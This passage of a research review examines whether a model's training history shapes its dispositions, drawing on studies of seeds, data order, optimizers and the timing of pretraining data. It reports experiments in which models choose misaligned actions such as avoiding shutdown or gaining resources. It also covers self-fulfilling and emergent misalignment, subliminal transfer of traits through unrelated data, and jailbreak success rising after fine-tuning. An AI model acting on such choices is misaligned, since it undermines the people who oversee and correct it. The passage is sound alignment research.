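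The results on regularization are harder to reconcile. *Comparing Dynamics* reports no significant difference when the networks had explicit regularization. In Kerr Winter and Janssen's main experiments, though, the regularized and underparameterized networks were both 30 neurons wide, while the overparameterized ones were 72, so the comparison doesn't show how a large regularized network would behave. Kerr Winter and Janssen argue that any explicit regularization penalty destroys the flat regions, which would bring back slopes for the weights to descend. This argument is relevant to language models because most are trained with weight decay.

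The two studies also differ on small networks. Kerr Winter and Janssen found no sign of caging, the temporary arrest that produces a plateau in a glass's correlations, in any of their three groups. Relaxation times also stayed finite at every temperature above zero, so they concluded that their networks have no clear glass phase. They suggest that a glass has cages of a typical size because its particles have a typical size, while the basins of a loss landscape can be narrow in some directions and very long in others. Their underparameterized networks did age, so timing doesn't explain the disagreement. Their waiting times covered less than a factor of ten, which is too little to establish how aging depends on $t_w$.

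They found that even when a network had enough weights to fit the data, whether it reached near-zero loss depended strongly on its starting point and its path through weight space. This is evidence only about loss, but it means that a run can fail to find a flat region even when the landscape has them.

### Memory without traps

A network can also remember its start permanently when its landscape has no traps at all. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, studied linear regression, whose loss is shaped like a bowl or a trough and has no barriers. They let the number of weights $d$ and the number of training examples $N$ become very large while keeping the ratio $\alpha = d/N$ fixed. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the effect of a small push to the weights dies away. If $\alpha$ is above 1, a fixed share of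 the push remains for ever:

$$R_\infty = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}$$

This happens for the same reason as in the two-weight example. With random inputs, $N$ examples constrain $N$ of the $d$ directions in weight space and leave the other $d-N$ unconstrained, so the fraction of the push that remains is $(d-N)/d$. That is half at two weights per example and 90% at ten.

This memory affects what the model does on new data. When $\alpha > 1$, the final error on new examples is

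$$\varepsilon_g = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,(v_0 + r) + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\sigma^2$$

where $v_0$ is the variance of the starting weights, $r$ is the average square of the true weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the training answers. Take $\alpha = 2$ and set $r$ and $\sigma^2$ to 1. A model whose weights start at zero ends with an error of 2.5, and one whose starting weights have a variance of 1 ends with an error of 3. Both fit the training data perfectly. With weight decay, the starting weights drop out of the formula for the final error.

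Something similar seems to happen in nonlinear networks. When Kerr Winter and Janssen set the temperature to zero in their large networks, the weights had a mean-square displacement of only about $10^{-16}$ after 100,000 steps. The weights kept whatever earlier training had put into them, because the loss had no slope left to move them.

Trapping and flatness need different remedies. If barriers held a bad disposition in place, a higher learning rate or more noise might get the model past them. If the disposition lies along a flat direction, there is no reason to expect longer training on the same data to correct it. Noise would make the weights drift, which could weaken the disposition or strengthen it. New examples on which the disposition raises the loss would give the direction a slope, and training could then move the model down that slope without crossing a barrier. Flatness would also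 tend to make larger models keep more of their early training, which is one possible source of primacy bias, the lasting influence of what a model learns first.

This is an inference from how weights move and from a linear model. None of these experiments measured honesty or any other disposition, and weights can move a long way without changing behaviour. The results also don't rule out traps in large networks, particularly if training stops before the loss is near zero.

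### Liquid and solid layers

An average over all the weights can hide differences between layers. In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a network in which the activity of the hidden neurons can fluctuate along with the weights, while the training images are fixed at one end and their labels at the other. They simulated the weights and neurons as physical particles at a very low temperature instead of using SGD. With the best settings, the trained weights classified about 98% of new handwritten digits correctly.

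In a ten-layer version trained on 2,000 images, the middle layers behaved like a liquid. Their relaxation times stopped growing after a waiting time of about 10,000, which suggests that these layers had reached equilibrium. The layers near the input and output behaved like a solid and were still out of equilibrium at that point. For long waiting times, their relaxation was too slow to measure within 500,000 time units. When copies of a partly trained network evolved separately, their middle layers soon had little in common, while their outer layers stayed alike. The solid region grew thicker as the number of training images per neuron in a layer increased.

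If this holds for ordinary networks, some layers could lose the effects of early training while others preserve them. But memory in the weights can be misleading, as the outer layers show. They froze into different solid states in networks with different random starts, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the fact that neurons can trade places without changing the function. An outer layer could therefore keep a permanent record of its random seed that has no effect on what the network does.

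### Grokking as slow relaxation

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare the early memorization in grokking to a liquid that cools too fast and becomes a glass, and the late generalization to the glass's slow relaxation towards equilibrium. By cooling they mean the rapid fall of the loss, especially under adaptive optimizers such as Adam, so a network can cool quickly even at a constant learning rate.

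Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on three tasks in arithmetic modulo 67, where only the remainder after division by 67 counts. They then used a method related to Wang–Landau sampling to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. In the two tasks that the network could learn, the typical low-loss solution generalized well, but ordinary training first reached a much rarer solution that only memorized. As the network moved from memorizing to the general rule, its loss did not rise and it passed through no region of unusually small volume, so they concluded that no barrier had held it back. They attribute the delay to the tiny gradients that remain once the training loss is low.

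Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights, grokking largely disappeared and training stayed close to the typical solutions. They also built a noisier optimizer that explores a wide range of loss values. With this optimizer, the network generalized after about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay after memorizing, even though there was no weight decay and the weights kept growing. Extra exploration, like weight decay, can therefore move a network off its memorized solution.

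The network couldn't learn the third task, and the typical low-loss solution didn't generalize either. This shows a limit of relaxation, which leads towards the solutions that fill the most volume, whether or not developers want them. The claim that there is no barrier is also uncertain, because the map has only two coordinates and a barrier in another direction might not appear on it. Rubin and colleagues had earlier found two separate free-energy minima in a different kind of network and described grokking as a jump between them.

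In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir explain the delay without glassy dynamics. They prove that with a small weight decay $\lambda$, training first follows the same path as it would without decay, until it reaches a connected set of points where the training loss has zero gradient. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, it begins to drift along that set towards smaller weights, so halving the decay roughly doubles the wait. In this account too, the early solution lasts because the force moving the weights away from it is very weak.

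Networks that grok and networks that learn steadily may end up with the same abilities but store them differently. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe compared the two routes on three simple tasks. Both produced the same features, but encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten. Training history therefore left a trace inside the networks, but this isn't evidence that their dispositions differed.

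### Two-time measurements on language models

There seem to be no published two-time measurements for a language model trained on ordinary text. The closest is *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, by Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer on an arithmetic task from the grokking study. At various waiting times they copied the network, trained the copies further while adding a very small amount of random noise to each copy's weights, and measured how similar the copies remained.

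Copies made at the start drifted apart in two steps, with a plateau while the network was memorizing. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes through the data stayed almost identical for a long time and separated only slightly later. Chan and colleagues interpret this as aging, but the weights were also moving far less by then. Their displacement over a window of 20 passes fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 after 100 passes, and to about 0.0001 by the end. Copies that barely move will stay alike even if nothing confines them. Chan and colleagues note that slow movement is not enough to establish glassy behaviour, since a falling learning rate can produce it.

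The researchers also borrowed a technique from physicists, who swap particles at random to make simulated glasses relax faster. They swapped pairs of weights within a layer whenever the network's path became too straight, and undid any swap that raised the training loss above its initial value. The network generalized after about 650 passes instead of about 3,000. Adding large random noise to the weights also sped up generalization. The training route changed how long the network took to find the general rule, but ordinary training found it too.

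Theory is moving towards larger networks. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) splits the two-time correlations of a simplified network into one part that depends only on the time between the two measurements and another that ages. Researchers could look for aging in real language models using the checkpoints that some developers publish, but the learning-rate schedule would distort the result. A better experiment would restart training from several checkpoints at the same constant learning rate and compare how fast each copy changes. It would need to track both the copies' weights and their answers to questions about honesty or harm.

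The result could differ between pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining usually ends while the loss is still falling, and the image classifiers showed aging while their loss was still falling. Fine-tuning billions of weights on a few thousand examples is closer to the case where the data leave the loss flat in most directions.

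## Repeating a run with another seed, data order or optimizer

If a training recipe determines a model's dispositions, repeating it with a different seed should produce a model that behaves the same way. Developers rarely check this on large models because each repeat takes as much compute as the original run. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and short fine-tuning runs.

### One changed weight

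Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small a change can send a run somewhere else. They trained a network for a while, copied it and slightly disturbed the copy's weights. Then they finished training both networks on the same batches, with every other source of randomness fixed, so any difference at the end came from the disturbance. They compared the finished networks in four ways:

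- the distance between their weights
- the loss barrier on the straight line between them
- the same barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's
- the similarity of their internal activations near the output

Changing a single weight in a small image classifier at the start of training was enough to put a large barrier between that network and an unchanged copy. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth the size of the starting weights left any barrier. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, so the two runs probably hadn't found the same solution with the neurons in a different order. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate both made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the effect of changes made at the start. Neither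 the barriers nor the distances between weights grew exponentially, as small differences do in a chaotic system, although the paper's title suggests chaos.

Networks with different weights can behave the same way, but two results suggest that the paired networks behaved differently despite their similar accuracy. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar activations, and averaging two networks' predictions raised accuracy more when their activations were less alike. Averaging identical predictions wouldn't change accuracy, so these networks must have made different mistakes. The pattern didn't hold for a vision transformer fine-tuned on images in 100 categories. The study also didn't compare the networks' answers on inputs unlike the training data, so it provides little evidence about dispositions.

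Fine-tuning was usually far more stable than training from random weights, but in language models longer pretraining sometimes made it less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a newer and larger model, less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that overfitting the pretraining data had made the models brittle.

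### Equal scores on familiar data

The best-known evidence that seeds can change behaviour comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

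Juneja and colleagues then linked such differences to the loss landscape in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023). Their fine-tuned models formed clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between clusters. Models in different clusters behaved differently on unfamiliar data. One cluster largely ignored word order, while another relied on rough rules about syntax.

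The speech-recognition study mentioned earlier shows the same pattern in a more recent model. Its six seeds matched on familiar recordings but not on new ones. All six runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, 78% of the spread between seeds on their main measure remained. Data order was therefore probably the main cause, though they didn't rule out small differences in how the hardware added up numbers.

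Ginjala and colleagues trained the model with three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression. Their main measure was the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, which is closer to a disposition than overall accuracy is. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for most of the variation in the gaps between genders and age groups.

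The seed mattered less with more data, but not with more training on the same data. With 460 hours of speech, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied speech, it did in only 6. Training for three passes over the original 460 hours instead of one increased the spread between seeds on the main measure by 20%. One would expect this if the differences between seeds lie along directions in which the training data leave the loss flat.

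### Fifty pretraining runs

The most thorough test of pretraining seeds is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It covers language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled and packed into batches.

Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, and the models learned to represent grammar and meaning on a similar schedule. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose loss suddenly jumped during training and which ended up less accurate. Their weight statistics looked abnormal well before their accuracy fell. But predicting a run's final accuracy partway through required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. By this measure, Hebbar and Hubinger's property E, the predictive power of the mid-training model, was weak until late in training.

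Individual answers were much less consistent than average accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, $\kappa$ settled at about 0.5. If each question had four options chosen equally often, chance agreement would be 25%, and this $\kappa$ would mean that two models gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. These models are weak and make many mistakes, so larger ones might agree more often.

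Of the things PolyPythias measured, gender bias is the closest to a disposition, and its scores varied widely between seeds. PolyPythias attributes this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. Ginjala and colleagues show how to check this kind of explanation. They expanded their set of accent recordings from 2,333 to 8,998, which made the uncertainty from the choice of recordings nine times smaller but hardly changed the spread between seeds, so the differences were in the models. A similar check on PolyPythias would need more and better questions about gender.

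*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage, using versions of the 160-million-weight model that differed only in starting weights or only in data order. The overall pattern stayed the same under both changes, though data order may have caused slightly more variation.

How much the seed matters also depends on the training method. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks with 40 seeds on each of several tasks and tracked statistics of their weights. On an arithmetic task with grokking, runs took different routes, and some needed thousands more passes through the data than others. On image classification, all 40 runs took the same route. Removing two standard components that smooth training made the image classifiers' routes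 vary too. Changes such as adding normalization made the grokking runs more alike. This supports the view that path dependence depends on the training process and isn't a general property of neural networks.

### Base model, seed and instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning seed on 32 cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement). To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, both directly and after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, scaled between −1 and 1.

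They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, which gave twelve models. The seed changed the bias scores slightly more than it changed scores on a test of knowledge. But when the researchers grouped the models by their pattern of biases, models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better separated groups:

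| Grouping | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 |
| Random | 0.014 |

Even models with the same base formed only loose groups, so pretraining outweighed fine-tuning but did not fully determine the biases. Pretraining also outweighed fine-tuning in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

This is evidence against the strong final-stage view, on which models that finish on the same data should end up alike. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training history, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. The study also did not repeat either model's pretraining, so it does not show whether a second OLMo trained on the same text with a new seed would have the same biases.

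### The same data in another order

Changing the seed usually changes several things at once, so researchers isolate the effect of data order by keeping the examples and starting weights fixed and changing only the sequence. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, reports an extreme effect on arithmetic modulo 9,973. The network was trained on 0.3% of the possible problems. With the usual reshuffling before every pass, it got 0.30% of new problems right after 5,000 passes. With two fixed orders, one of them random but the same on every pass, it got 99.5% right, after 487 passes in one case and 659 in the other, and did not show the long delay of grokking. A third order, designed to impede learning, prevented it from learning the task.

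LeDoux attributes this to small effects that arise because training updates don't commute. Reshuffling makes these effects point in random directions, so they mostly cancel. Over 10,000 steps, effects of equal size add up to about 100 times a single effect if their directions are random, and 10,000 times if they all point the same way. In this task, the successful networks also learned solutions based on the same main frequency whatever the seed for their starting weights, and the order of the examples determined that frequency.

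An effect caused by data order would be hard to find by inspecting the data, because every example is legitimate. LeDoux raises this as a safety concern when one model influences another's training. But a fixed random order needs many passes to build up its effect, and language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

A small language-model experiment found a much smaller effect of data order. Chan (2026), in *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence*, tested whether an ancient Chinese ordering of 64 symbols makes a good order for training batches. The models had about 11.5 million weights and trained for five minutes. On an Apple computer, the ancient order, a random shuffle, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy all gave results within seed noise of the original order, apart from one marginal result in a deeper model. On an Nvidia graphics card, the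 orders differed by up to 0.11 bits per byte, more than the full range of 0.041 across 30 seeds. Chan attributes those gaps to the software that compiled the model, because they didn't appear on the Apple computer. Without that comparison, they could have been mistaken for an effect of data order on learning.

Chan rearranged batches only within groups of 64, so the experiment doesn't rule out effects from longer-range order. But *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) also found little difference between three orderings of the same selected warm-up data. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranged from 7.67 to 7.70.

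Order can matter more when there are few examples. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) fine-tuned models on ten shuffles of each of ten small subsets of translation data. Order accounted for 53% to 90% of the variation in translation quality with 100 examples, and 65% to 94% with 500. These percentages don't show how large the differences in quality were. All these order experiments measured accuracy, loss or translation quality, and none tested honesty or harmlessness.

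### Different optimizers at equal loss

Changing the optimizer leaves the loss landscape alone and changes only how training moves across it. If the landscape decides, the choice of optimizer should therefore make little difference to the solution. Muon, an optimizer that several developers have recently adopted for language models, allows a clear test because it treats gradients so differently from SGD. It takes the gradient for a whole matrix of weights and splits it into separate directions with different strengths, written $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths. Then it makes all the strengths equal:

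$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top$$

SGD moves furthest in the gradient's strongest directions, so it tends to learn the most prominent feature first. Muon tends to learn all the features at the same time.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that changing the optimizer can change how a network generalizes even when training loss is equal. The small linear network in the experiment had seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to turn every number into the same target vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of sources. SGD and a simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but the network trained with SGD learned the shared rule and handled the other 35 pairs, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorized the pairs it had seen.

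In another experiment, each training image contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the two conflicted, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Hubinger attributed a similar preference, for colour over shape, to simplicity, but here the preferred feature changed with the optimizer while the data stayed the same.

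Neither optimizer is always better at avoiding such shortcuts. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam did better than SGD on six datasets with misleading shortcuts. It also proves, for a simplified network and dataset, that gradient descent learns a straight boundary between two classes while a simplified Adam learns a bent one. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with Muon did better on corrupted images and text. Each optimizer got the same amount of training rather than stopping at the same loss, so some of that advantage may come from Muon's faster progress.

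The optimizer may also affect how much a model retains from earlier training. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on several tasks in sequence and found that they forgot less with Shampoo, which accounts for how weights interact, than with Adam. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that language models forgot less of their pretraining when they were fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. Keeping the same optimizer made little difference to their scores on later tasks.

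The best evidence that optimizers don't matter much comes from ordinary language-model pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimizers. They tested whether the difference in loss between two models is the same for every token $d$:

$$L(\theta,d) - L(\theta',d) = C$$

After about 2,000 steps, one model was better than the other by nearly the same amount everywhere, and nearly the same tokens were hard for both, even when the models had different starting weights. But the optimizers had reached different weights, and the models' internal activations became less alike as training went on. Training on scientific papers or code instead of web pages broke the pattern.

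This supports the landscape view for average prediction, but the agreement is less complete than the formula suggests. The main test compared losses averaged over groups of tokens, which can hide differences on single answers like those in PolyPythias. The agreement also weakened on text unlike the training data, and there was no clear sign of it on random tokens. Models with very similar losses on ordinary text could therefore still behave differently in unusual situations.

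### Traits that pass through a shared start

Few of these studies measured a disposition that matters directly for alignment. The speech model's unequal error rates, the gender-bias scores and the cognitive biases come closest. Emergent misalignment also varies between fine-tuning seeds. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, does measure such a disposition, but it addresses a different question, whether one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it.

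Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student became fond of owls too. Misalignment could transfer the same way. But the transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On the number sequences, its outputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small step towards those outputs under a squared-error loss, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

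$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, even if the numbers have no visible connection to owls. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Two models with equal scores can thus respond differently to the same fine-tuning data because they started from different weights. That would make the starting weights a source of latent traces. Different base models usually differ in more than their seed, so the comparison between language models isn't clean evidence for this. Cloud and colleagues isolated the starting weights in a small digit classifier, and the transfer again depended on a shared start. The PolyPythias models would allow a similar test on language models that differ only in seed, although even the largest may be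 too small to have stable preferences.

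## How the order of pretraining data affects the finished model

Early pretraining data can affect how the finished assistant behaves if later training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Most experiments on this change both the content and the timing of the data, so it is often hard to tell which caused a difference.

### Critical periods and ossification

Some animal abilities develop normally only if the right experience comes during an early window that biologists call a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for such periods in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred stage lasted long enough, the networks' accuracy was permanently lower. Networks that started with upside-down pictures recovered, probably because turning a picture over keeps the fine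 detail that blurring removes.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues described a similar effect in language models. Pretraining on English usually helped a model learn Python code. But with plenty of code to train on, small pretrained models ended up worse than models that had started from random weights. They called this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights. Both studies measured loss or accuracy, and they show that early data can interfere with later learning, but not that a behaviour learned early survives later training.

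Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) come closer to finding a latent trace in *Lost but not erased*, a study of speech recognition. They trained models on one language, usually for 8,400 updates, and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. When models switched from German to French, their accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. Models scored 25.4% on scrambled audio, so the sound of German was no longer helping. Accuracy on French ended at 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

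The adopted models relearned their first language 14% faster than models never trained on it, even though these scores had shown no trace of the early language. The trace was in the lowest four of the twelve layers, and replacing the earliest layers with those of a model without the early language removed much of the advantage. The adopted models' internal resemblance to a model of the first language also stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on the second. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the low layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them.

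This is a latent trace, but it consisted of information about sounds, and the upper eight layers kept almost none of it. A disposition such as honesty presumably depends on more abstract concepts.

### Alignment pretraining

The internet contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict this text might learn to associate AI assistants with such behaviour, and then behave that way when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

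The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For a second, they used a list of terms to filter out text about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

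The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. On the covered questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training. Removing text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

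On the held-back questions, the good documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. The bad documents didn't change the rate on these questions. In a separate comparison, fiction with kind AI characters helped much less than documents about situations like those in the test. What the models learned from the good documents may therefore be fairly specific to high-stakes decisions by AI systems.

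All four models then went through identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. Under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. This difference after identical post-training counts against the view that the final-stage data alone determine a model's dispositions, at least for post-training of this length. It doesn't count against the all-data view, because the two models had different data overall.

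Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues used only one seed per model. Their error bars measure variation across eight versions of the prompts rather than across training runs. A difference in seeds is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points, but it could easily explain a gap of two. They also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily, so it is unknown whether the gap would remain after such training.

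The gap persisted through some further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, misalignment stayed close to its level after post-training. They saw no sign of elasticity, a drift back towards the behaviour learned in pretraining. However, the good documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

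### Separating content from timing

Tice and colleagues also trained models on the synthetic documents only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a tenth of what the models in the main experiment were trained on. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the covered questions.

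| Synthetic documents | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with the helpful-and-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Good AI, at the end only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
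| Bad AI, at the end only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

Before post-training, the documents seen last had the largest effect in both directions, although there were far fewer of them. Post-training then undid more of what the model had learned late. The rate rose by 14 points, from 0.9% to 15.2%, for the model that saw good documents only at the end, and by 4 points for the model that saw them throughout. This might mean that what a model learns early lasts longer, but the second model had also trained on about ten times as many of the good documents.

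The scores after post-training give little support to the idea that good data must come early. The model trained on good documents throughout scored 13.2%, and the model trained on them only at the end scored 15.2%, where lower is better. A model that got the documents during midtraining is a closer comparison for the end-only model, because both used the same 500 million tokens, and it did worse, at 24.2%. But the documents were also more concentrated in the end-only run, where they made up half of the final billion tokens, compared with about 1% of midtraining.

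Surprisingly, the model that read about bad AI throughout ended up better behaved than the model with no synthetic documents, at 26.9% against 34.9%. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that a lot of early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They draw on *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which found that making a tenth of the pretraining data toxic raised a model's toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5. However, that model then responded better to prompting and steering against toxicity than a model trained on clean data. A model that has seen a lot of toxic text may represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier for later training to suppress.

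That explanation has to account for the models trained on documents about bad AI only late, which ended up worse than the baseline. Perhaps the distinct representation takes more time or data to form. Part of the improvement also came before post-training. In the model trained on such documents throughout, misalignment fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the documents were still appearing at the same rate. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this. If the effect is real, the early data did have a lasting influence, but it made a good disposition easier to train rather than preserving a bad one.

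### The same values, early or late

A cleaner test of timing gives more support to the case for history. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write first-person comments on about 10% of their pretraining documents, judging each document against a constitution, a written list of values the finished assistant should hold. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training data. A special marker preceded each comment and later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

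One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another was trained on them only during midtraining, here meaning the final part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. To equalize the data, the researchers showed the second model each commented document again in midtraining but trained it only on the comment. Both models were therefore trained to predict exactly the same tokens, and both finished with the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. Their training differed in little besides the order of the data.

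Among models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, the one with early comments chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments, which did no better than a model with no comments. The model with early comments also did better on questions about the constitution, by 14 points on the harder ones. When the researchers ranked the values implied by the models' choices, truthfulness and justice came first for models with early comments, while learning and creativity came first for all the others.

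However, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, the late comments worked as well as the early ones or slightly better. Whether early data have a lasting advantage therefore depends on the behaviour measured, even within the same pair of models.

In a smaller experiment, with a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of early training grows with scale. But two experiments are too few to establish a trend, and these differ in both model size and amount of data. The researchers measured values from the probability a model gave each option, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The study did not use reinforcement learning either.

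The early model's extra benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Most of it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts instead of answers rewritten in the style of the comments. The early values were then only latent, but a different fine-tuning set could bring them out. In another test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, on average, while a model without comments in pretraining never did, so those citations can only have come from pretraining.

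The early models stayed ahead on values when the researchers varied the share of safety examples among these 300,000 conversations from 0% to 60%. A defender of the final-stage view can say that 300,000 conversations were too few for the models to converge. The researchers also fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, which weakened the values of every model, but the early models kept their lead. The chemistry examples contain little about moral choices, so there was little reason to expect them to make the models more alike on the dilemmas. Every model also became much less resistant to jailbreaks, and the success rate of one attack rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented this and restored most of the lost values.

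### When safety data should start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether introducing safety data earlier is always better. They used models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten with warnings, examples of refusals and, in some runs, a tag that marked harmful text. Three models started on the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and until then saw only text that was already safe. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

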